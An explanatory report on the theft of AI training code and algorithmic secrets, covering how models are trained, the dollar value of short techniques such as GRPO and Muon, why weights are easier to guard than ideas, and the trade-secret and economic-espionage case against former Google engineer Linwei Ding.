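# Theft of AI training code and the national-security concern about rival states acquiring it

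## Training code, algorithmic secrets and model weights

Training code is the software developers use to make an artificial intelligence model. It prepares the data, defines the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep most of this code private. Some of it contains algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A technique that took a company months of experiments and millions of dollars to find may be short enough to send in a single message. A rival state that obtained it could, in principle, train stronger models on the chips it already owns.

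In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September, Google's threat analysts wrote that hackers with a range of motives had gone after "proprietary AI models and source code" (CNN, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). On the same day, the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese firms of mass distillation (training one model on another's answers). China's embassy and foreign ministry rejected the charge. Distillation requires no access to the original model's code or weights, so the accusation does not concern stolen training code.

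### How developers train a model

The basic method for training a language model is public and short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a single 200-line file that trains a small language model and then runs it. The file contains everything the method needs, and Karpathy wrote in *microgpt* that "everything else is just efficiency". But efficiency is most of the work in building a leading model, and it accounts for most of what companies keep secret.

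Developers begin by gathering text from the internet and other sources. Their programs remove duplicates, filter out poor or harmful material and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies rarely disclose this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of it for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a mixture of about 6 trillion for the main stage of training. The team wrote new software to find duplicates at that scale and devised new methods for deciding how much of each kind of text to include. A better mixture produces a better model for the same computing cost, so companies have reason to keep the recipe for it secret.

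Another program defines the architecture, meaning the number of layers in the network and how they connect. Most current models use the transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism lets the model weigh how much each part of a text matters for the word it is processing.

Pre-training then sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The program feeds the model a batch of text and has it predict each next token. It scores the errors as a loss, L, which is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. For every weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly; together these slopes form the gradient, ∇L. The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights w, follows a rule that in its simplest form reads

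w(new) = w(old) − η∇L

where η, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. Adam, the optimizer in Karpathy's file, also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each step by them. The loop repeats until the run has used up its data. A change to the update rule, or to the schedule by which η shrinks, may take only a line or two, yet it acts on every step of the run.

That run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Coordinating so many chips is a large software problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists some of the known solutions: splitting the optimizer's records among the chips, recomputing intermediate results instead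 of storing them, and doing the arithmetic at lower precision. These techniques are all public now, but companies have reason to keep the ones that succeed them private.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Code matters as much here as in pre-training. For example, improvements to the Olmo team's reinforcement-learning software made that stage four times as fast.

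The Olmo team also published its training costs. The larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, including restarts after crashes. The total excludes the cost of the research that produced the training recipe. A thief of algorithmic secrets would get the benefit of that research without paying for it.

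### Models, algorithms, data and hardware

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divides what an AI company has to lose into the models themselves and the three inputs that go into them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

To steal a model, a thief needs its file of weights. Toner estimates that this file is several terabytes for a leading model, so removing it is difficult but possible. Algorithmic secrets include architectures, training recipes, research ideas and what she calls "nuggets of practical know-how". These often take only a few sentences to write down, perhaps one, which an intruder could copy from an internal document or a chat channel. Training data is bulkier. It includes text collections of several trillion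 words, examples that people wrote to order, and rankings of one answer against another. Such data can also leak from suppliers. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which provides training data to leading US developers. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, but a stolen design is of limited use without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

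Training code spans more than one of Toner's categories. It implements the algorithms, but it also records how a company filters its data, and parts of it may be tailored to one make of chip. "AI secrets" in a news story can mean any of these things, and the consequences of their theft differ a good deal.

### What each would give a thief

A thief who has only an idea, such as that a certain change to the optimizer works at large scale, has no file to run. A competent team could write and test its own version without repeating the failed experiments that led to the idea. A group without chips or engineers could do little with it except pass it on.

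The code that implements an idea contains the exact settings and the small details that a verbal summary leaves out. Those details can decide whether a technique works at all. But engineers write such code to fit their company's other software and its particular chips, so an outsider may have to rewrite much of it.

A full training codebase contains many ideas and the order in which to apply them. RAND's study mentions complete training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines. A thief who also had suitable data, enough chips and people who understood the system could try to repeat the whole training process. Without those resources, the thief would have only a very detailed set of instructions. The stolen code would also become outdated as the company improved its own copy.

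By contrast, whoever has a model's weights can run it almost at once, and can retrain it for new purposes or remove its safeguards, without doing any research of their own. They still need chips to run it, though far fewer than training required. The weights reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but not how to build the next model.

Toner reports a broad view that weights deserve protection first. The RAND paper argues that certain techniques are in some respects worth more than any single model, because a developer can apply them to every later one. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference-based training that made chatbots helpful. A rival that obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a usable model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The two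 rankings can be reconciled because the value of each asset depends on who steals it. Weights help anyone able to run a model, while techniques help only those who can already train one, a much smaller group that includes Chinese companies.

### Why there are secrets at all

For most of the field's recent history there was less to steal, because researchers published their methods. Google scientists described the transformer in an open paper in 2017, and it became a fundamental component of the models built by OpenAI, a competitor, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

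Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has since become more careful about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies.

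According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of 95 notable AI models from 2025 without their training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The list of notable models is hand-picked, so the figures describe prominent models rather than all of AI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index's questions and the addition of new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, disclosed its training compute (the processing power used to train a model) in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute are among the subjects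 on which companies disclose least.

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders run it but does not necessarily show them how its makers trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let outsiders download models, yet they averaged just 30 on the same index.

Some projects are still fully open. The Olmo 3 release includes the data, the code for every stage and the intermediate versions of the model, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announced a similarly complete release in September 2026. These projects affect what a theft would be worth, because a thief gains only what the public recipes lack. Those recipes can produce strong models. Stanford HAI found that an Olmo model performed comparably on several benchmarks to Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI with nearly 90 times as many parameters (weights). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*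 (2026) credits progress at the frontier mainly to compute, so it is debatable how much of that progress the remaining secrets explain.

### Theft and the other ways knowledge spreads

A technique can pass between companies by several routes, only some of which are wrongful. In theft, someone takes protected material without permission, whether an employee who copies files or an intruder who breaks in. In a leak, the holder discloses material by mistake, for example in a careless software release. The RAND study also warns of leaks through casual conversations and conference talks, where an employee gives away a technique without noticing.

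A sale is usually a separate event that follows a theft. The seller may have no use for the material, but RAND points out that a thief without chips or engineers could still pass a secret to someone who has both. An offer to sell does not by itself prove that the material is genuine or that anyone bought it.

Far more knowledge probably moves through ordinary hiring. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and a leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI that June. Such employees are not allowed to take files or disclose their old employer's trade secrets. But trade-secret law does not cover their general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes,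 citing the scholar John Villasenor. This boundary is hard to enforce when the secret is a single sentence that the employee remembers. DeepMind has tried to slow this movement of knowledge with noncompete clauses that keep some former employees out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

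Companies can discover the same technique without any contact, since two teams working on the same problem from the same published papers may well arrive at the same answer. A hint can also be enough. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying, others could look for their own way to do it. RAND counts the likely time until someone else finds a technique as part of that technique's "shelf life", which is only weeks for some techniques.

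This complicates any accusation of theft, because a company may end up with much the same model whether it stole a technique, hired someone who knew it or worked it out for itself. Investigators cannot tell from similarity alone which of these happened; they need access records, copied files or witnesses. Toner does not doubt that Chinese firms copy from American ones, but told the senators that Chinese engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that theft alone explains their progress.

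## How a few lines of code can be worth $100 million

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the theft of algorithmic secrets at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was listing proposals he had made to the White House, including more government help against industrial espionage. "There are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," he said, according to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

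Amodei did not name a technique or explain the figure. It could mean what a secret cost to find, what it saves its owner, or what a rival would pay for it. He was also asking for help, which gave him a reason to pick a striking number. Outsiders can at least work out the saving, which depends only on the cost of training and how much the technique reduces the compute needed.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that training a model costs C, and that a technique has a compute multiplier of m, so that the same performance takes m times less compute. The model now costs C/m, and the saving is

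saving = C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

If C is $1 billion and m is 1.1, the bill falls to $909 million and the technique saves about $91 million. The size of the bill matters as much as the quality of the technique:

| Compute multiplier | $10 million bill | $100 million bill | $1 billion bill | $10 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million | $99 million |
| 1.1 | $0.9 million | $9 million | $91 million | $909 million |
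| 2 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |

A 1% gain in training efficiency saves almost $100 million on a $10 billion training bill. No technique could save that much on a $100 million bill.

In practice, companies rarely keep the money they save. Amodei told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, but spending was rising roughly tenfold because smarter models are worth more. A company that spends $1 billion with the technique gets a model that would have cost $1.1 billion without it. Measured that way, the technique is worth C(m − 1), or exactly $100 million.

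Gains also multiply. Seven techniques with a multiplier of 1.1 each give 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, which nearly halves the bill. On a $1 billion bill, each technique would save $91 million alone, but all seven together save $487 million rather than $636 million, because each one reduces a bill that the others have already reduced. They may save less still if two of them fix the same problem.

It is harder to decide what to count as C. Amodei said the field was "getting to" models that cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to train, but many important models cost far less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and many used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company disclosed that December. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about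 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ would take some 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate used earlier for the Olmo model, that would cost roughly $140 million. A multiplier of 1.1 would save at most $13 million on such a run, and saving $100 million would take a multiplier of about 3.5.

But a company uses a good technique for several models a year and for the experiments that lead up to them, which can cost more than the final run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its V3 model. A 10% gain on that run alone would have saved about half a million dollars. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the $5.6 million left out earlier research and test runs, and outside analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Amodei likewise said that DeepSeek and Anthropic had both spent billions on the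 research and effort around their models, though not all of that would have gone on chips.

So C should be all the computing to which a company applies the technique. With a multiplier of 1.1, the saving reaches $100 million once that computing would otherwise have cost $1.1 billion. Amodei's figure is therefore believable for a company that uses that much computing, even without a spectacular discovery. In one of the RAND study's imagined scenarios, a stolen training recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, but that recipe combines several techniques, and its value is an illustration rather than an estimate.

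### What short techniques look like

Outsiders cannot inspect the secrets themselves, but many published techniques were once somebody's private advantage. RAND's appendix lists several dozen examples, and some are remarkably small. Gradient clipping, which stops one bad batch of data from wrecking the weights, takes a single line:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, and c is a limit the programmer chooses. If the gradient is longer than c, the program shortens it.

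Another entry on the list requires no code. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text with a similar compute budget. Their finding can be summarized as a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers had been publishing formulas for how performance grows with size since 2020, but the most influential of them had favored larger models over more text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that people in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

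**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a reinforcement learning method. Training this way requires comparing each answer's score with the model's usual score on that question. The older standard method, also on RAND's list, trains a second network to predict the usual score, and that network is often about as large as the model itself.

DeepSeek's researchers got rid of it in their 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. Their program has the model answer the same question many times, 64 in their experiments, and compares the answers with one another:

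Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose the model answers a question four times, and two right answers score 1 while two wrong ones score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The optimizer then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four is right, it gets about +1.7, and the optimizer increases its likelihood more strongly, because a success on a hard question is more informative.

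This formula takes one line of code and removes the memory and computing that the second network needed. In the DeepSeek paper, training with GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. That result compares the model before and after the whole reinforcement-learning stage. Because it doesn't compare GRPO with the older method using the same amount of compute, it can't be used to calculate a compute multiplier for the formula alone.

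**Muon.** There is a measured multiplier for Muon, an optimizer that the researcher Keller Jordan published in late 2024. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon handles all the weights in a layer together, as a matrix W:

M ← μM + G

O ← orthogonalise(M)

W ← W − ηO

G is the gradient and M a running total of recent gradients, in which the number μ makes older ones fade. In an ordinary update a few directions of change tend to dominate and the rest barely register. The middle line evens them out, so that the layer learns in all directions at a similar rate. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating one short formula five times:

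X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

where X starts as a rescaled copy of M, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. The whole optimizer comes to a few dozen lines at most.

Jordan had shown that it worked on small models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested it on larger ones in *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) and found that in long runs the weights grew too large. The team changed the last line to

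W ← W − η(0.2√max(p, q) × O + λW)

The term λW shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The square root, in which p and q are the matrix's height and width, keeps step sizes consistent across layers of different shapes. With these changes, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW, the common version of Adam, with about 52% of the compute. That is a multiplier of about 1.9, which would save $480 million on a $1 billion compute bill. Moonshot then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens.

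*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, found a much smaller gain after tuning every competing optimizer with equal care. Part of a reported multiplier can therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. The best methods of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, little of the gain would remain at the size of a leading model.

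Other techniques become more valuable with scale. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives the invented example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but might improve it by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such effects are well known among researchers, and some techniques do harm in small runs. A team that tested one of these only in a small run would probably discard it. The most valuable part of a secret may then be the fact that the technique works at full size, which only a company that has paid for large runs can know.

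Muon became known through the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of about 45 minutes. By 2026, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast and brought the record under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Muon, the third entry in the series, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, which made training 26% faster, compared with a little over 4% for the average improvement.

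The volunteers' 82 improvements together save less than $12 per run, which is what the original run cost at $2 per chip-hour. The same percentage saving on a $1 billion run would be $970 million, but nobody should expect it to carry over, because the volunteers' model has only 124 million parameters and some of the tricks work only on a model that small or on the particular chips used.

### What the few lines leave out

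The public record of the speedrun lists only the ideas that worked. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the effort behind them in two ways, by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by asking an AI model to judge each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. If it is right, the contest's 33-fold speed-up, equal to about 350 successive gains of 1%, would have taken some 5,600 hours of work, worth nearly $900,000.

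Failed experiments cost far more at a leading company. A speedrun contestant can learn whether an idea works within minutes, for about a dollar. A company has to repeat its promising experiments at larger and larger sizes, because small tests can make an idea look better or worse than it is at full size. The final code doesn't include the results of these experiments, so someone who copies it does not learn which similar variations fail, and may have to rediscover this when adapting the technique to a different model.

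Tuning is another hidden cost, because each setting takes little space to write down but may have taken many training runs to settle. GRPO users must choose a group size and find questions on which the model's answers vary in quality, since the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. Muon users must choose a learning rate and a value for λ. They must also know which weights to leave out, since Jordan recommends a conventional optimizer for the model's input and output layers.

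The system around a formula takes more code than the formula itself. Muon works on whole matrices, but a large training system splits its records among many chips, so Moonshot had to write a distributed version that brings the pieces together when they are needed. GRPO requires software that can generate huge numbers of answers quickly and send them back for training. A company that already has such a system can add a new formula in an afternoon. Anyone else would have to build the system first, which is harder, so whether a rival state could use the formula depends largely on what it has already built.

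### How fast algorithms improve

The value of a secret also depends on how quickly the rest of the field improves. By the usual estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Seven gains of 10% have almost the same effect as one halving, so a company with a secret 10% gain was about five weeks ahead on that measure. Unless a rival had already solved the same problem another way, it would still benefit from stealing the secret, because the gain would multiply the rival's own.

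Later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month figure with Amodei's guess of fourfold a year and another group's estimate of threefold, and treats the three as independent sources that nearly agree. However, they do not measure quite the same thing, because the threefold estimate is based on the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, rather than the cost of training them.

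Growth in compute has also contributed to AI progress. The RAND study reports that the compute used for leading models grew about fivefold a year while algorithms improved about threefold. Together, these increased effective compute 15-fold a year. Algorithms contributed about two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply.

More recent evidence from inside OpenAI is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the company published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, which it had held back from training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which METR published two days after the release, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until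 February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or better data as well as when it finds a better method. The chart does not separate these, so it does not show that OpenAI's algorithms started improving seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI doing some of the work, but it does not say how much came from research and how much from compute. One commentator, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the most likely explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, and when it succeeded, two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused compute took effect almost at once.

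The measurements themselves may be flawed. The blogger thezvi suggests in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts that it is.

Loss also doesn't reflect the value of secrets about reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and so leaves this measure unchanged. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives this warning alongside Anthropic's own loss curve. According to figures IT之家 took from Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876,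 but scores 137, below o1 and o3. A secret about reinforcement learning, such as GRPO would have been before DeepSeek published it, could therefore be worth a great deal without changing OpenAI's loss curve.

AI systems may soon change the pace again. In July 2026 METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the nanoGPT speedrun. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and stronger models have since replaced both. METR (2026) cautioned that agents might do well on textbook problems but still add little to leading companies' highly optimised methods. By November, however, Pachocki reported that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and he thought an avalanche of basic advances in pre-training was conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, an individual secret may lose its value sooner, because a rival's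 AI could find the same technique. A company with better AI could also hold more secrets at any one time.

### A kilobyte against two terabytes

A short technique is also much easier to move than a model. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, compares a month's theft of each. It assumes 1 kilobyte for the most useful secrets and 2 terabytes for the weights of a leading model, and calls the difference "around a million times". The figures actually give a much larger one:

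2 terabytes / 1 kilobyte = (2 × 10¹²) / 10³ = 2 × 10⁹

The weights are two billion times larger than the kilobyte of text describing the technique. Both sizes are assumptions made for a forecast, but they are reasonable. A kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, and the Muon formulas above would easily fit in it. Even if a thief needed a thousand times as much text to make a technique work, the weights would still be two million times larger.

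This difference matters for defence. A data centre must send the model's answers to customers, but its operator can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If less than 33 gigabytes a day can get out, copying a 2-terabyte file takes more than two months, which gives the company time to notice the theft or replace the model with a newer one. Dean treats such limits as the main step towards protecting weights from criminal groups and insiders.

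The same limit cannot prevent the theft of a short technique. A technique that fits in a kilobyte would use one part in 33 million of that daily allowance, so a message containing it would not stand out by size from ordinary traffic. No operator could set the limit low enough to stop it and still run a business.

The secret can also leak without passing through the data centre. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees of a leading company had fairly broad access to its algorithmic secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

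## The Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 of its confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while arranging to run technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions that August, and both sides have appealed. Most of the files described Google's chips and the software that runs thousands of them together. The charges do not mention model weights or any short learning technique like those in the previous section.

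### From Google's data centres to a start-up in Shanghai

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. His work helped the company's GPUs, the AI chips it buys from an outside supplier, run efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

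Ding began uploading that information to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company, offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding flew to China that October, stayed for five months and took part in meetings with Rongshu's investors. He continued uploading files until 2 May 2023. By the end of that month he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. He did not tell Google about either role, although his contract barred outside work that competed with Google's business.

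Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, which divides the work of training a large model among thousands of chips. Ding took the company to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, and in November 2023 he pitched it to investors in Beijing. A company document that he sent to a group chat that month referred to experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

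In December Ding drafted an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese state uses such programmes to offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring expertise from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China raise its computing infrastructure to the international level.

### What he took

Published counts of the stolen material differ because prosecutors kept finding more and because they did not claim that all of it was secret. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), with four theft charges, referred to more than 500 files. The February 2025 version doubled that figure and raised the number of charges to 14. After the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only part of this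 supported the charges: the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, and Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that jurors had to review a little over 100 documents.

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the TPU, the AI chip that Google designs: the inner workings of its main components, the design and performance of the chips and the machines built around them, and the software that distributes work among them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and the software that links them. The last two covered a custom network card, which moves data quickly between machines, and its software. The 2024 indictment gives more detail on some of these, listing specifications for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU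 and the software design of Google's cluster management system. Google did not announce a sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, a year after Ding's uploads ended.

Ding took hardware designs and design documents for infrastructure software, rather than working code. Zhisuan could have done little with the chip designs without a factory to make the chips. It could more easily have applied the ideas in the cluster software, since any developer with thousands of chips has to keep them all in use.

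### How Google found out

Google had most of the security controls expected of a large company. It logged employees' network activity, required two-factor authentication at login, checked badges at its doors and monitored certain data transfers to and from its network. Ding still kept uploading files for almost a year. He moved text through an ordinary note-taking program before uploading it, which prosecutors believe helped him avoid immediate detection.

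Limits on access did not stop him either, because Google let staff read the files if their duties related to the subject, and Ding qualified. But he worked on GPUs, and three of the seven categories were about TPUs, so a narrower rule might have kept some of the material from him. The US "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but it would not have applied to Ding because he was a permanent resident.

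Google first noticed Ding's uploads on or about 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the thousand files in the first account, and Google did not find them for another three weeks. After signing the statement, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, which the Justice Department says happened less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

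Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed another employee, an intern according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Google told the FBI within days, The Wire China reports, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

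Investigators used Google's logs to reconstruct the theft, but only 19 months after it began. By then Ding had spent five months in China, taken on two undisclosed jobs and uploaded files in bulk. Insider-threat programmes try to connect clues like these sooner.

### Two offences in one law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Both involve taking, copying or knowingly receiving a trade secret without permission. For either one, prosecutors must show that the information really was a trade secret, which means that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it had economic value because others did not know it. Google's badges, logs and confidentiality agreements mattered in court for this reason, even though they had not prevented the theft. The two crimes differ mainly in what the thief had in mind:

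| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent or a body it controls |
| What prosecutors must prove about intent | The thief meant to bring about that economic benefit, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer | The thief knew or intended that the government would benefit |
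| Maximum sentence for each charge | 10 years and a $250,000 fine | 15 years and a $5 million fine |

In 2025 Ding's lawyers asked Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco, to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that a person can violate section 1831 without any contact with a government, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. He let the charges go to trial partly because of a company memo about working with Chinese public universities and local governments, according to PYMNTS. But he wrote in June 2025 that the prosecution's theory that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", in a ruling summarised in Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

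### Why the jury convicted and the judge did not agree

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors asked the jury to infer Ding's intent from his plans for making Zhisuan succeed. They did not show that any official had requested or received the files. His presentations to investors quoted national policies encouraging AI development, and he had applied to the talent programme. Prosecutors also offered evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies by assisting one or both with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. They argued that if the company's success depended on serving the Chinese state, Ding knew that stealing for the company would also benefit the state.

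The defence replied that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that Ding had never carried out the plans attributed to him. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jurors, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The law does not require any of those acts for a conviction, though intent is harder to prove without them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 charges. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

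The espionage half of the verdict did not stand because the evidence about the Chinese state dated from after the copying. The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but every dated item in the superseding indictment offered to show that Ding intended to benefit the government is from November or December 2023. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was "a real stretch" to infer what Ding wanted in April from what he did in the autumn.

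The prosecutors responded that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that the download in December 2023 continued the same crime, which would have put the later evidence within the period of the crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that the prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo agreed and said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

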